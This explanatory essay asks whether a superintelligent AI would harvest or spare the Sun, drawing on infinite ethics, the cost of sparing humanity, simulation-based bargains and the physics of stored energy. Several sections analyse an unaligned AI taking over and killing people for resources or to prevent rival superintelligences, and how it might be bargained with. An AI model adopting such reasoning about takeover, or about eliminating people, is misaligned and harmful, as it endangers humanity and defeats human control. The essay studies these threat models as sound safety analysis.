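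An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the whole universe could also have no reason to use up the Sun. According to Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, a leading but disputed theory of the early universe implies that every local event has infinitely many near-perfect duplicates. If so, there would already be infinitely many paperclips, and turning the Sun into more would not raise the total. This would hold even if all the others were beyond the event horizon, so resources that the AI could never reach would affect what it did here. They would not affect an AI that counted only what it owned.

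A bounded goal that counted the whole universe would have the same problem. If R is infinite, 1 − e^(−R/K) is exactly 1, so the AI would already have the highest possible score.

Most repairs compare outcomes place by place. Suppose that harvesting a star destroys 1 unit of value there and creates 3 units somewhere else. The differences at each place are

−1, +3, 0, 0, 0, …

and they add up to 2. Harvesting is therefore better, even though the total is infinite either way. Tarsney and Wilkinson call this principle Sum of Differences and find that almost every proposal for extending such theories to infinite worlds implies it. An AI that can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe can then reason as if only that part existed, which gives it back its reason to use the local stars.

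In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) distinguishes between infinite totals of different sizes. He uses the hyperreals, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes many infinite ones, and represents an endless sum by the list of its running totals. The list for 1 + 1 + 1 + … is 1, 2, 3, …, which represents the number he calls ω. Raising the first term from 1 to 2 changes the list to 2, 3, 4, …, which is ω + 1. An AI that used this arithmetic would count a finite addition to an infinite total as a gain, but only if it kept the places in a fixed order. If it put a new 1 at the front of the sum and moved the other terms along, the running totals would again be 1, 2, 3, … and the gain would disappear.

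Ord's method also weakens one argument that a rational AI must have a bounded goal. Many decision theorists reject unbounded goals because of gambles like the St Petersburg game, which pays 2^n with a probability of 1 in 2^n for every positive whole number n. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. In ordinary arithmetic, a 50 percent chance of playing has the same infinite value, although playing for certain is clearly better. With hyperreals, playing is worth ω and a 50 percent chance of playing is worth ω/2, so an AI with an unbounded goal could still prefer playing for certain.

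Discounting is a simpler fix. If each place counts 1 percent less than the one before, the endless sum 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … comes to 100, so a small addition changes the total again. If nearby value counts most, an AI has an especially strong reason to use the local stars. However, discounting gives up the idea that value matters equally everywhere. Taking the average value per galaxy would not help, because no finite change can alter the average of an infinite universe.

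Comparing outcomes place by place becomes harder if an AI's choice has infinitely many effects. Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* says this could happen through exotic physics or without any causal link. For example, an AI might reason that infinitely many copies of itself were making the same decision about their own suns. The differences would then be −1, +3, −1, +3 and so on. Their sum depends on the order in which the AI adds them, so Sum of Differences gives no answer.

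An AI that had no way to compare infinite outcomes would have no reason to harvest the Sun or to do anything its developers asked. The developers would probably notice and replace it with one that could make decisions.

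## Would an AI spare the Sun if it cost almost nothing?

An AI with no concern for people would not spare the Sun, or even Earth's small share of its light, however few resources that took. Even very slight concern might lead an AI to keep people alive, because doing so would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The two sides of this dispute mostly agree on how small the sacrifice would be, but disagree about whether an AI would want to make it. An AI that did might still save only the people, since they could survive without the Sun.

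### Arnault's $77

Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, often claim that Earth is safe because space is so large. Yudkowsky wrote MIRI's essay in September 2024 to answer them. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion. A swarm that left a gap for Earth would give up about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but being rich gives him no reason to, so he would do it only if he wanted to.

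An AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need much of the Solar System to do it. Yudkowsky points out that 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Several commenters on MIRI's essay objected to the comparison. They pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times as much as $77. They also argued that he has a good reason to turn strangers down, since giving $77 to everyone alive would take over $600 billion, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare. Another commenter replied that others, such as earlier AI models, might have just as good a claim as people. Giving away Earth's share of sunlight 2.2 billion times would use up the Sun's whole output, so the AI would still need a reason to choose people.

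People might hope to trade for their sunlight instead. The economic principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes its own, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

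The example assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist. Comparative advantage shows that the AI would gain something by trading with people, but trade protects them only if the AI would gain more from it than from using their land and sunlight itself. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the cost of their hay.

### Why not take both?

In 2023, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, responded to some people who expected an AI to ignore Earth and mine asteroids because so much of the available energy is elsewhere. Soares replied that the AI can use all of the asteroids, the Sun and Earth's living things, as long as each yields more than it takes to harvest.

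An AI would gain very little energy from burning living things. Soares recalled, without rechecking, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day. Even if that were true of the whole planet, burning all life on Earth would yield only as much energy as the Sun radiates in 0.4 milliseconds. An AI might want that fuel at the very beginning, but it would have little reason to once it had solar collectors in space.

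Soares also argued that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them might be easier than guarding against that. The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed, replying that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person and use little energy compared with what people's bodies need.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that hardly anyone keeps a pile of 41 stones at home, even though it would take almost no effort. They also think that an AI that spared Earth would give up more than the planet's share of sunlight. The AI would start on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and the rock to build probes. Doing without them would slow its expansion,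 and galaxies would pass out of reach during the delay.

### What sparing people or Earth would cost

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025) also identifies delay as the AI's main loss from sparing people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers an AI that has already taken power and wants to expand as fast as possible. It could build up its industry, pause to move everyone into shelters, and then carry on. He guesses that the pause would delay it by less than a month. At Ord's rate of one part in 5 billion a year, a month's delay would lose the AI about 2 × 10^-11 of the reachable galaxies.

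Keeping Earth habitable would take longer, because industry gives off heat. Suppose the AI's factories on Earth began by using as much energy as people use now and tripled in size every year, like the swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. After about four years, their waste heat would equal 1 percent of the incoming sunlight, enough to warm Earth by roughly 1°C. After about eight years, it would equal all of the sunlight. An AI that wanted a living planet would therefore have to move its industry into space early. Greenblatt estimates this delay at less than three years and probably less than one.

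The AI would also have to let sunlight through to Earth, and the figure of 4.5 × 10^-10 is the minimum share of the Sun's light this would take. Because the Sun appears from Earth as a disc rather than a point, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a hole about 860,000 kilometres wide for the whole disc to be visible. About 1/70,000 of the Sun's light would pass through the hole, roughly 30,000 times as much as reaches Earth. The AI could catch most of the excess with more collectors closer to Earth.

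The hole would have to follow Earth around, as If Anyone Builds It explains, although collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. The AI would also have to aim its waste heat away. A swarm that turned all the Sun's light into heat would send Earth about as much energy in infrared as sunlight brings now. With the hole open too, Earth would absorb more than twice as much energy as it does today. (Soares expected Earth to freeze behind a complete swarm. The infrared could keep it warm, but plants couldn't live on it.)

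### What sparing the Sun would cost

Once an AI had spread to other galaxies, the Sun would be one of about 10^22 stars within its reach. In a discussion below his notes, Greenblatt says that a patient AI could give people a whole star after the first few decades and lose far less than 10^-20 of all galactic resources. A year's delay, by comparison, loses about 2 trillion stars. Giving up the Sun would be a large sacrifice only while the AI was still getting started.

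A commenter on Taylor's *On Eating the Sun* thought that sparing the Sun needn't delay even the start of an AI's expansion by much. The AI could build its industry with a swarm so thin that nobody on Earth would notice the missing light. It could then send probes to Alpha Centauri and other nearby stars and dismantle those instead, losing at most a few years. The commenter also saw no reason to be confident that the first AI to take over would care about the last few stars at the edge of the reachable universe. An AI would need to hurry only if it cared about those stars, as one with a linear goal would.

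The claim about energy is plausible, since launching probes takes so little of the Sun's light. An AI that refused to collect any sunlight would lose more time, because by the earlier figures it would need about 40 years to reach the nearest star and build a swarm there.

| What the AI spares | Likely delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in shelters | Under 1 month | Under 2 × 10^-11 | 800 gigawatts for their bodies |
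| Earth as a living planet | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | Under 6 × 10^-10 | Earth's matter and at least 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light |
| The Sun's matter, but not all its light | A few years | About 10^-9 | One star's mass |
| The Sun and all its light | About 40 years | About 8 × 10^-9 | One star |

The delays are guesses, and the shares are right only for an AI that is almost perfectly patient. An AI that discounts the future by 0.1 percent a year would lose about one part in 12,000 of its expected value by starting a month late, roughly five million times the loss in the first row.

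Sparing Earth and sparing the Sun can also conflict. The Sun is slowly brightening, so an AI that wanted to preserve Earth for billions of years might have to remove some of the Sun's mass. It could also dismantle the Sun entirely and light Earth with fusion-powered lamps, though Earth would still need something to orbit. Supplying Earth with today's level of sunlight for five billion years would take about 4 × 10^19 kilograms of hydrogen at perfect efficiency, or 2 × 10^-11 of the Sun's mass.

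### The case for slight concern

A commenter on MIRI's essay complained that Yudkowsky had ignored the best opposing arguments. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made those arguments in 2023 in comments on two of Soares's posts. Shulman agreed with nearly all of what Christiano said in the first.

Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. With so little to gain, he argues, even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than the resources. Humanity willingly spends more than a trillionth of its income, or about $100 a year in total, on many things, including protecting the environment and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

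Humans, the only example we have of highly intelligent minds, care slightly about weaker creatures and what those creatures want. Christiano estimates that they devote more than a millionth of their resources to this kindness. Soares and Yudkowsky think that human kindness depended on accidents of evolution that training won't repeat. Christiano replies that training has its own influences that favour kindness, because developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for treating people well.

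One example is weak evidence about minds that developers make in a completely different way, but it is a reason not to be nearly certain that an AI would have no kindness at all, which is the view Christiano was criticising. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent, mainly because AIs might fight each other, kill people to win power, or have other plans for Earth.

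Greenblatt makes a similar argument with numbers. He estimates about an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, counting both its own concern and compensation from others. He thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70 percent chance that it would protect people from the AI's industrial expansion.

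An AI with a slight motive to spare the Sun could still fail to do so for three reasons. It might be so impatient that even a month seemed too long to wait. Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never get around to something so unimportant, much as people neglect easy things they would quite like to do.

Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". He later became less optimistic and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25 percent to about 35 percent, though nobody can yet test such estimates.

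### Caring a little may not be caring enough

Critics of Greenblatt's notes said he had confused caring slightly about something with being willing to spend a small share of resources on it. One of them imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper likes apples a little, but spends the whole budget on peaches rather than 1 percent of it on apples.

Some simple algebra shows when each side is right. Let W be everything the AI could reach, c the share it loses by sparing people, and v the value it places on their survival. An AI with a linear goal loses cW, so it spares people only if

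v > cW.

An AI that values resources by their logarithm loses ln W − ln(W(1 − c)), which is almost exactly c when c is small. It spares people if

v > c.

For a month's delay, c is about 1.7 × 10^-11. If W is 10^22 stars, the linear AI must value people's survival as much as 170 billion stars. The logarithmic AI only has to value their survival at 1.7 × 10^-11 points, on a scale where doubling its resources is worth 0.69.

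If sparing people would delay a linear AI's expansion, a larger reachable universe makes it less likely to spare them, because the same delay loses more stars. The size of the reachable universe makes no difference to the logarithmic AI. Both results count against the claim that people are safe because space is large. In a universe with no event horizon, waiting would postpone the AI's arrival at each galaxy without putting any out of reach, so its loss would depend on how patient it is.

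Greenblatt answered that he had in mind an AI that would spend a billionth of its resources on people however rich it became. Humans often care this way. He says even people who want to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. One critic called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect the same of a superintelligence, since ignoring the scale of what it gives up would make it worse at many other tasks. But the logarithmic AI isn't making that mistake, because it tracks exactly how many stars it loses and places very little value on each one. Neither side can show which kind of goal training would produce.

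Another commenter compared people with the computers an AI could make from the same matter. The commenter allowed each person 100 times their body weight for food and shelter, and assumed a computer could do 10^35 operations per second for each kilogram. Keeping one person alive would then displace a computer that does about 10^39 operations per second. The commenter estimated that all existing computers would need 3 billion years to do what that computer does in one second. The assumed speed per kilogram is far beyond that of any known machine, and the comparison matters only to an AI that always has a use for more computing.

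### Concern for the wrong thing

An AI might care about people without leaving them as they are. Soares compared this to how people who decided to preserve nature might also redesign it so that wild animals stopped suffering. An AI that liked something about humans might replace them with an improved version, which he wouldn't count as survival.

Christiano thinks this misdescribes kindness. People who wanted to help a weaker species would normally try another plan if they found that the species hated the first one. Soares answered that a species with inconsistent wishes might accept every step of a plan and still reach an outcome it would have rejected at the outset. During the exchange, his view did shift a little towards expecting an AI to keep people alive but change them to suit its own preferences. A commenter on MIRI's essay warned that some of those fates could be worse than death.

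The ways of keeping people alive that take the fewest resources wouldn't protect the Sun. Greenblatt suggests that scanning people's brains and running them as software might use only a trillionth of the AI's resources, equivalent to a delay of about two days. People would disagree about whether this counted as staying alive. The software could run near any star, and storing it without running it would take hardly any energy.

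### Payment from somewhere else

If the AI didn't care about people, someone else might pay it to spare them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens who wanted them. But these buyers might not want the people on Earth, let alone the Sun.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humans somewhere build a safe superintelligence and settle much of the universe, they could run many simulations of civilisations like ours at the moment when a dangerous AI takes over. If a simulated AI committed itself to leaving people free on Earth for at least a billion years, they would reward it with ten real planets. A real AI that couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations might leave people free in case it was.

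Let p be the chance, in the AI's view, that it is in such a simulation. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p. An AI that simply wants more planets should therefore accept when

10p > 1 − p,

which means that p must be above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Matolcsi accepts that the real cost might be a year's delay, not a planet, and thinks that a successful civilisation could afford to pay for that too. He even suggests simulating unusually small universes, so that an AI would suspect that far more resources existed outside. In that case, an AI might spare Earth because of resources that it could never reach by travelling.

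Soares doubts that the successful humans could offer enough. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Suppose that humanity could now succeed only if 75 quantum events with even odds all went its way. Humanity would then succeed in about one in 4 × 10^22 branches. If the survivors offered all 10^22 of their stars, the expected amount for an AI in a losing branch would be about a quarter of a star.

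Matolcsi replies that the successful humans could belong to a civilisation that resembled ours 200 years ago and then did better, rather than to a branch that split off today. The chance of that seems much higher than one in 10^22. His proposal could still fail if the AI thinks someone else is more likely to be running the simulation, or doesn't take the idea seriously. It would also do little to stop an AI from killing people while it was taking power. The agreement also covers only Earth, so an AI could keep it and still harvest the rest of the Sun's light.

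### Resources or values?

The two sides differ little over how much the AI would have to give up. Yudkowsky puts it at less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and Greenblatt and Christiano put it at no more than about a billionth of everything within reach. Even if all three were wrong by a factor of ten, none of them would have much reason to change his mind.

Their disagreement about resources is mainly about time and competition. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI by about a month, but he thinks that MIRI's picture of extremely fast progress implies only hours or days. With a shorter delay, the AI would give up less by sparing people. Competition would make any delay matter more. If two AIs are racing for the same galaxies, a lead of a few days could decide which of them gets most of those galaxies. The AI that paused could then lose a great deal to its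 rival, even though the two together would lose only a tiny share of the total.

The rest of the dispute is about values, so counting stars or galaxies can't settle it. It depends on whether training gives an AI any concern for people, whether that concern outweighs what the AI could do with a few galaxies, and whether it is for the people now alive. To protect the Sun, the AI would need a more specific concern, either for the Sun itself or for the wishes of people who wanted it left alone.

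## Would scarcity make an AI burn its stars or store them?

Scarcity would give a patient AI a reason to store much of a star's fuel. It would have to take control of the star early, because an untended star wastes fuel all the time. The Sun turns about 600 million tonnes of hydrogen into helium every second, and almost all the energy escapes into space. An AI that wanted to save the Sun's fuel would therefore put the Sun out, which would be no better for people on Earth than burning it faster.

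### What an untended star wastes

How much an AI would lose by letting stars shine depends on how it can get energy from matter. If it could turn mass completely into energy, it would lose very little, since a star gives up only about 0.07 percent of its mass as light. If fusion were the best it could do, it would lose a much larger share of its usable energy. Fusing all the Sun's remaining hydrogen into helium would release about 9 × 10^44 joules. The Sun will radiate about a tenth of that before it leaves the main sequence, and it will burn still more hydrogen as a red giant. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* cites an estimate that fusion will reduce hydrogen to about 20 percent of ordinary matter over about a trillion years, compared with about 70 percent in the Sun today.

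Storage looks worthwhile on these numbers. Taking the Sun apart would use about as much energy as it radiates in 24 million years, and would save more than five billion years' worth. The AI could keep the gas in 14 cold balls, because hydrogen doesn't ignite in a body lighter than about 80 Jupiters.

There is no great hurry, though. Each year the Sun uses up about one part in 70 billion of its fusion energy, while the expansion of the universe puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of range. An AI with a limited supply would lose galaxies about 15 times faster than fuel, so it would send its probes first.

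### Why colder surroundings make energy go further

Saved fuel might also become more useful over time. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature.

To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it held before. N random bits can be in any of 2^N arrangements, but N erased bits can be in only one, so their entropy (a measure of disorder) falls by Nk ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of something else must rise by at least as much. If that something is a large body at temperature T, it has to absorb heat equal to T times the rise in its entropy. The energy needed to erase one bit is therefore at least

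E = kT ln 2.

This is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature and about a hundred times less at 2.7 kelvin, the present temperature of the cosmic microwave background.

As space expands, the background temperature halves each time distances double. If dark energy stays constant, faint radiation from the cosmic horizon stops the cooling at about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. Reaching that temperature takes about 100 halvings, or 1.2 trillion years if distances double every 12 billion years. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* gives a similar figure of 1.4 trillion years. A joule of energy would then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now.

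### The aestivation hypothesis

Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković used this factor in 2017 to suggest why humans see no aliens. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season. Their idea is that old civilisations have claimed their territory and are now waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković list six assumptions:

1. Some civilisations matured long before humanity.
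2. They can expand over large regions and control what is there.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. They can hold their territory against others.
5. At least some of them choose to aestivate.
6. Aestivation is mostly invisible.

Sandberg doesn't think this is the most likely explanation. Mind Matters (2020) quotes him as writing that aliens probably don't exist or are very far away. But the reasoning about energy would apply to an AI whether or not aliens exist.

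If the reasoning is right, an AI could get more computation from the Earth's mass-energy by using it late than from the whole observable universe by burning it today. Even then, the AI should still use energy slowly, because using it quickly would warm its machines. For a machine that radiates its heat from a fixed area, temperature rises as the fourth root of power, so using energy 16 times more slowly halves its temperature and doubles the total number of bits it can erase from the same energy.

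The factor of 10^30 is a theoretical maximum. The table shows what an AI could do if it turned all the ordinary matter in a supercluster of galaxies into energy and used that energy in machines spread over a sphere 160 million light-years in radius.

| Working temperature | How long the energy lasts | Bits erased | Gain over erasing at 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K | Not fixed | 7 × 10^84 | 1 |
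| 8 × 10^-6 K | 10^33 years | 2 × 10^90 | About 400,000 |
| 10^-8 K | 6 × 10^44 years | 2 × 10^93 | About 300 million |
| Near 10^-30 K | About 10^130 years | 10^115 | About 10^30 |

(The paper prints 10^80 for the second row, but its inputs give about 10^90.) In the last row, the machine must pause for about 100 quadrillion years after each erasure to shed the heat. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković consider the third row more realistic, because below about 10^-8 kelvin most errors come from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling doesn't prevent. Even that row's figure holds only if matter lasts far longer than 10^34 years, the minimum they give for the life of a proton.

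Waiting also requires extreme patience. The number of bits a joule can erase grows by only about one part in 17 billion a year. An AI would do better to use its energy now if it discounted the future faster than that, or if its yearly risk of losing its store to accident or theft were greater. The paper's answer to discounting is that a civilisation able to pause itself wouldn't experience the wait. This addresses boredom, but an accident can still happen during the pause.

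### Is there any need to wait?

The main criticism concerns where the entropy goes. Charles Bennett, one of the founders of the physics of computation, argues with Hanson and Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that the hypothesis assumes an AI must dump the entropy into the background radiation. They point out that the universe is full of things that aren't in equilibrium with each other, all of which can absorb entropy.

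Take two equal blocks of metal, each with heat capacity C, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100. An engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts the entropy into the colder block. This can go on until both blocks reach 250 kelvin. The total entropy of the blocks has then risen by

C ln(250² / (400 × 100)) ≈ 0.45 C,

which is enough to erase about 0.64 C/k bits. The temperature of the background doesn't appear in the sum, so the AI would gain nothing by waiting for it to fall. Bennett and colleagues put the rule simply: one unit of unused entropy capacity erases one bit, at any time.

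In their model, waiting pays only after an AI has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it all to one temperature. The background is then the only colder thing left. If matter with heat capacity C is at temperature T_R and the background is at T, the AI can erase at most

N = (C / k ln 2) · (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits. When T is very small, N is nearly proportional to 1/T, as the aestivation hypothesis predicts. An AI that used up every small temperature difference as it appeared would get almost nothing after its first round. Cutting the temperature drop into steps half as large doubles the number of steps but makes each worth only a quarter as much, so the total shrinks towards zero.

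Even at that stage, the AI may have an alternative to waiting. It could build a large empty box, trap some background radiation inside and use it as another cold body. It could repeat this for as long as it found more matter to build with. The falling temperature is therefore an extra reason to take control of matter, including matter that is cold and inert.

Bennett and colleagues warn that their model leaves out the expansion of space and treats the background as infinitely large. A more realistic model might undermine both sides' arguments. The coldest temperatures also depend on untested physics. If the photon had even a tiny mass, far below what experiments can detect, the background radiation would behave differently at those temperatures.

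### What survives of the argument

The criticism refutes the claim that a patient AI should sit idle, but saving energy still has much of its value. In the example of the two blocks, all the energy is still in the metal after the AI has erased its bits. If the AI insulated the blocks until the background reached its final temperature, then according to the formula it could erase about 10^32 times as many bits as it did the first time, so it would still do nearly all its computing later.

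A patient AI shouldn't release heat into space while the sky is still warm, which Bennett and colleagues compare to eating the seed corn. Stars release heat this way constantly, and so do Dyson swarms that radiate their waste heat into space. Both sides of the dispute therefore give the AI a reason to take control of a star and stop the heat loss.

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* argues against this conclusion for starlight, on the grounds that a loss of 0.07 percent is too small to bother preventing. But the gain of 10^30 multiplies whatever energy is left, so an AI that loses 0.07 percent of its energy now also loses 0.07 percent of the computing it could have done later. Across 10^22 stars, the loss equals the mass of about 7 × 10^18 stars. An AI with a linear goal would prevent it if prevention took less energy than it saved.

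Besides the energy lost as starlight, about 2.5 percent of the matter that forms stars ends up in black holes, where it can no longer be used as building material. The paper suggests preventing this by adding dust to gas clouds, so that they break up into smaller stars. For a galaxy like ours, about three Earth masses of dust a year might be enough. So even an AI that was waiting for the universe to cool would have engineering to do long before then.

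### Dyson's plan for thinking more and more slowly

An AI might need much less fuel if it were willing to think slowly, as in the hibernation plan mentioned earlier. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, based the plan on the assumption that a copy of a living thing, built to work at half the temperature, would have the same experiences at half the speed. One moment of thought then needs energy

kQT,

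where Q measures the complexity of the thinker. Dyson put it at about 10^23 bits for a person and 10^33 for humanity.

Cooling alone isn't enough. The heat that a thinker produces falls as T², but the most it can radiate falls as T³, so below some temperature it can't get rid of its heat. Hibernation solves this, because the radiator keeps working while the thinker sleeps. Suppose that the temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall as t^(−α). The total amounts of thought and energy are then proportional to

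∫ t^(−2α) dt and ∫ t^(−3α) dt.

If α is more than 1/3 and no more than 1/2, the first integral, total thinking, grows without limit, while the second, total energy use, stays finite. With α = 3/8, a society as complex as humanity could think forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Krauss and Starkman objected that the plan runs into a minimum temperature. If T is now that minimum, a store of energy E allows at most E/(kQT) moments of thought. That number could still be enormous, because at the final temperature of the background, a moment of thought for all humanity would need only about 4 × 10^-20 joules.

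Even if dark energy faded away, the plan might still fail because a finite machine stops working once it gets cold enough. Such a machine has a finite number of states, separated by gaps in energy that it can then no longer cross. In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) accepted this argument for digital machines but not for analog ones. His example, borrowed from a Fred Hoyle novel, was a cloud of charged dust grains. As the cloud expands, each grain has more possible states, so the cloud never freezes. It could also store memories in quantities that vary smoothly, such as the angle between two stars, but nobody knows how to build such a machine.

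Slow thought would let an AI last indefinitely, but the available energy would still limit its size. If eight hours of sunlight could support one humanity-sized society indefinitely, the Sun's remaining light could support more than five trillion. An AI content to be the size of one such society could leave the Sun almost untouched, but an expansionist AI would want the rest of the light so it could keep growing.

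### When mass matters more than power

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasing. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and gives back one. If the answer is 0, any of three inputs could have produced it, so information has been lost. A reversible computer keeps enough information to work backwards from any step. It records its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs in reverse to restore its memory to its starting state. In principle, it needs energy only to set up the input and write down the answer.

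Reversible computing saves energy partly by using more matter, because it needs extra memory to keep the intermediate results. A simple version that saved one bit at each of a trillion steps would need a trillion extra bits.

Some energy use remains, because machines make errors and correcting them means erasing bits. Speed matters too. Bennett and colleagues note that driving a computation forward causes a kind of friction, which is smaller when each step takes longer. But errors keep arriving in the meantime. If a step takes time t, its total cost has the form

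a/t + bt,

where a stands for friction and b for errors. The cost is lowest at t = √(a/b). An AI short of energy should therefore compute at a certain slow speed, which is different from not computing at all.

More matter also reduces errors, because a heavier bit is less likely to flip by accident. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković estimate that the atoms in a supercluster with a mass of 10^43 kilograms could store about 10^69 bits. At the same ratio, the Sun could store about 2 × 10^56 bits. An AI using such a memory might run out of atoms long before energy.

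It would then have less reason to put stars out. A star loses hardly any mass by shining, and fusion turns hydrogen into heavier elements that may be better for building computers. Such an AI might let the Sun burn for a while and take its matter later, though it would have to act before the Sun shed much of its gas as a red giant.

### The same star with and without a limit

If the AI's supply were unlimited and wasting energy had no downside, it would have no reason to save the Sun's fuel, because it could replace any energy that escaped. The table compares the two cases for an AI that cares only about resources.

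| Type of AI | Limited supply | Unlimited supply, waste costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, short of energy if supply is limited | Takes control early, slows or stops the burning, and stores the fuel | Has no reason to save fuel and may let the star shine |
| Patient, short of matter if supply is limited | May let the star burn for a while, then takes its matter | Has no need for this star's matter |
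| Impatient | Collects the light and uses the fuel quickly | Uses whatever source is most convenient |

The right-hand column applies only if the unlimited supply is available immediately. An endless but distant supply would only weaken the AI's reason to save the Sun's fuel, just as a cheap, unlimited substitute for oil weakens an owner's reason to leave oil in the ground under Hotelling's rule.

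An unlimited supply could therefore make a patient AI more wasteful but less likely to put out the Sun. With a limited supply, the AI might dismantle the Sun within a few million years and leave most of the hydrogen unused for a trillion years. Bennett and colleagues add, half-jokingly, that such a civilisation might keep a few stars burning as public art.

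## How would rival civilisations change the answer?

Rivals would limit how much of the universe an AI could take, even if the universe were endless. They might also make it use the local stars sooner, depending mainly on how close they are. A rival AI in the Solar System would give it a strong reason to hurry, but aliens hundreds of millions of light-years away would give it very little reason.

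### A race between colonists

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how colonists would behave after settlement had spread between the stars for a very long time. A ship lands at an unclaimed star and builds a colony, which launches more ships. The colonists in the lead find every star empty, but more and more stars are taken by the time slower colonists arrive. After enough generations, the colonists at the front all descend from whoever moved outward fastest, whatever the first settlers wanted.

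If a ship flies a distance x at speed v, and its colony waits s years before launching the next ships, the colonists advance at an average speed of

x / (s + x/v).

The colony must also replace itself. If it launches N ships and one in A survives the trip, it founds N/A new colonies on average. If N/A were greater than 1 at the front, some colony could pull ahead by launching a little sooner or aiming a little farther, so the front is stable only when N/A equals 1. A colony might launch a trillion ships and, on average, found only one other colony.

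Colonists at the front would use a lot of resources to make their ships tougher. Suppose that the risk is the same in every light-year and that a trillion ships must leave for one to arrive. Halving the risk per light-year would reduce that number to a million, so a colony would put up to a million times as many resources into each ship to halve the risk.

But they would wait before leaving, because while a colony's machines are multiplying quickly, a short delay lets it launch many more ships. Hanson finds that if the risk per light-year is constant, colonists at the front launch only after local growth starts to slow. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, growth stays fast until Mercury's material runs out, so an AI under this kind of pressure would probably build most of its Dyson swarm before sending many probes.

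### What the front leaves behind

Hanson compares the colonisation front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the tree trunks. Colonists use whatever lets them grow quickly and ignore the rest. Colonists who fall behind still have their ancestors' preferences, so they rush after the front instead of settling down. He expects most starlight and most stellar mass to go unused, because large engineering projects would take too long to yield benefits.

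Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, published 15 years later, cast doubt on the part about starlight. If machines can build a swarm in 31 years, colonists could start collecting a star's light with little delay. Dismantling a star is much slower, and Taylor allowed 10,000 years for half the Sun. The table shows how much each project would slow colonists whose ships travel at half the speed of light.

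| Distance between stops (light-years) | Average speed with 31-year stops (share of light speed) | Average speed with 10,000-year stops (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 8% |
| 1 million | 50% | 49.8% |

Colonists who move from one star to the next would fall far behind if they stayed to dismantle each one, but those who cross between galaxies could stop to dismantle stars and lose only half a percent of their speed. They would also have fewer generations for selection to act on. Sandberg draws the same contrast between Hanson's short trips and his own plan with Armstrong, but notes that the plan isn't optimised for speed, so competition among the colonists might change it.

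Hanson accepts that slower colonists with different preferences could follow the first wave and take the stars it left unused. In an April 1998 e-mail, he called it plausible that such "squatters" would arise by mutation, but said he hadn't modelled them.

### Could anyone stop the race?

The result depends on three assumptions: the colonists' values vary or change over time, each colony is free to act on its own values, and nobody can enforce a claim to a star that nobody has reached.

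In a March 1998 mailing-list reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson explained why property rights would be hard to enforce. Without such rights, colonists already move at the fastest speed they can sustain, so enforcement could only slow them down. If someone then got ahead, the effort needed to catch them would rise roughly exponentially with their lead.

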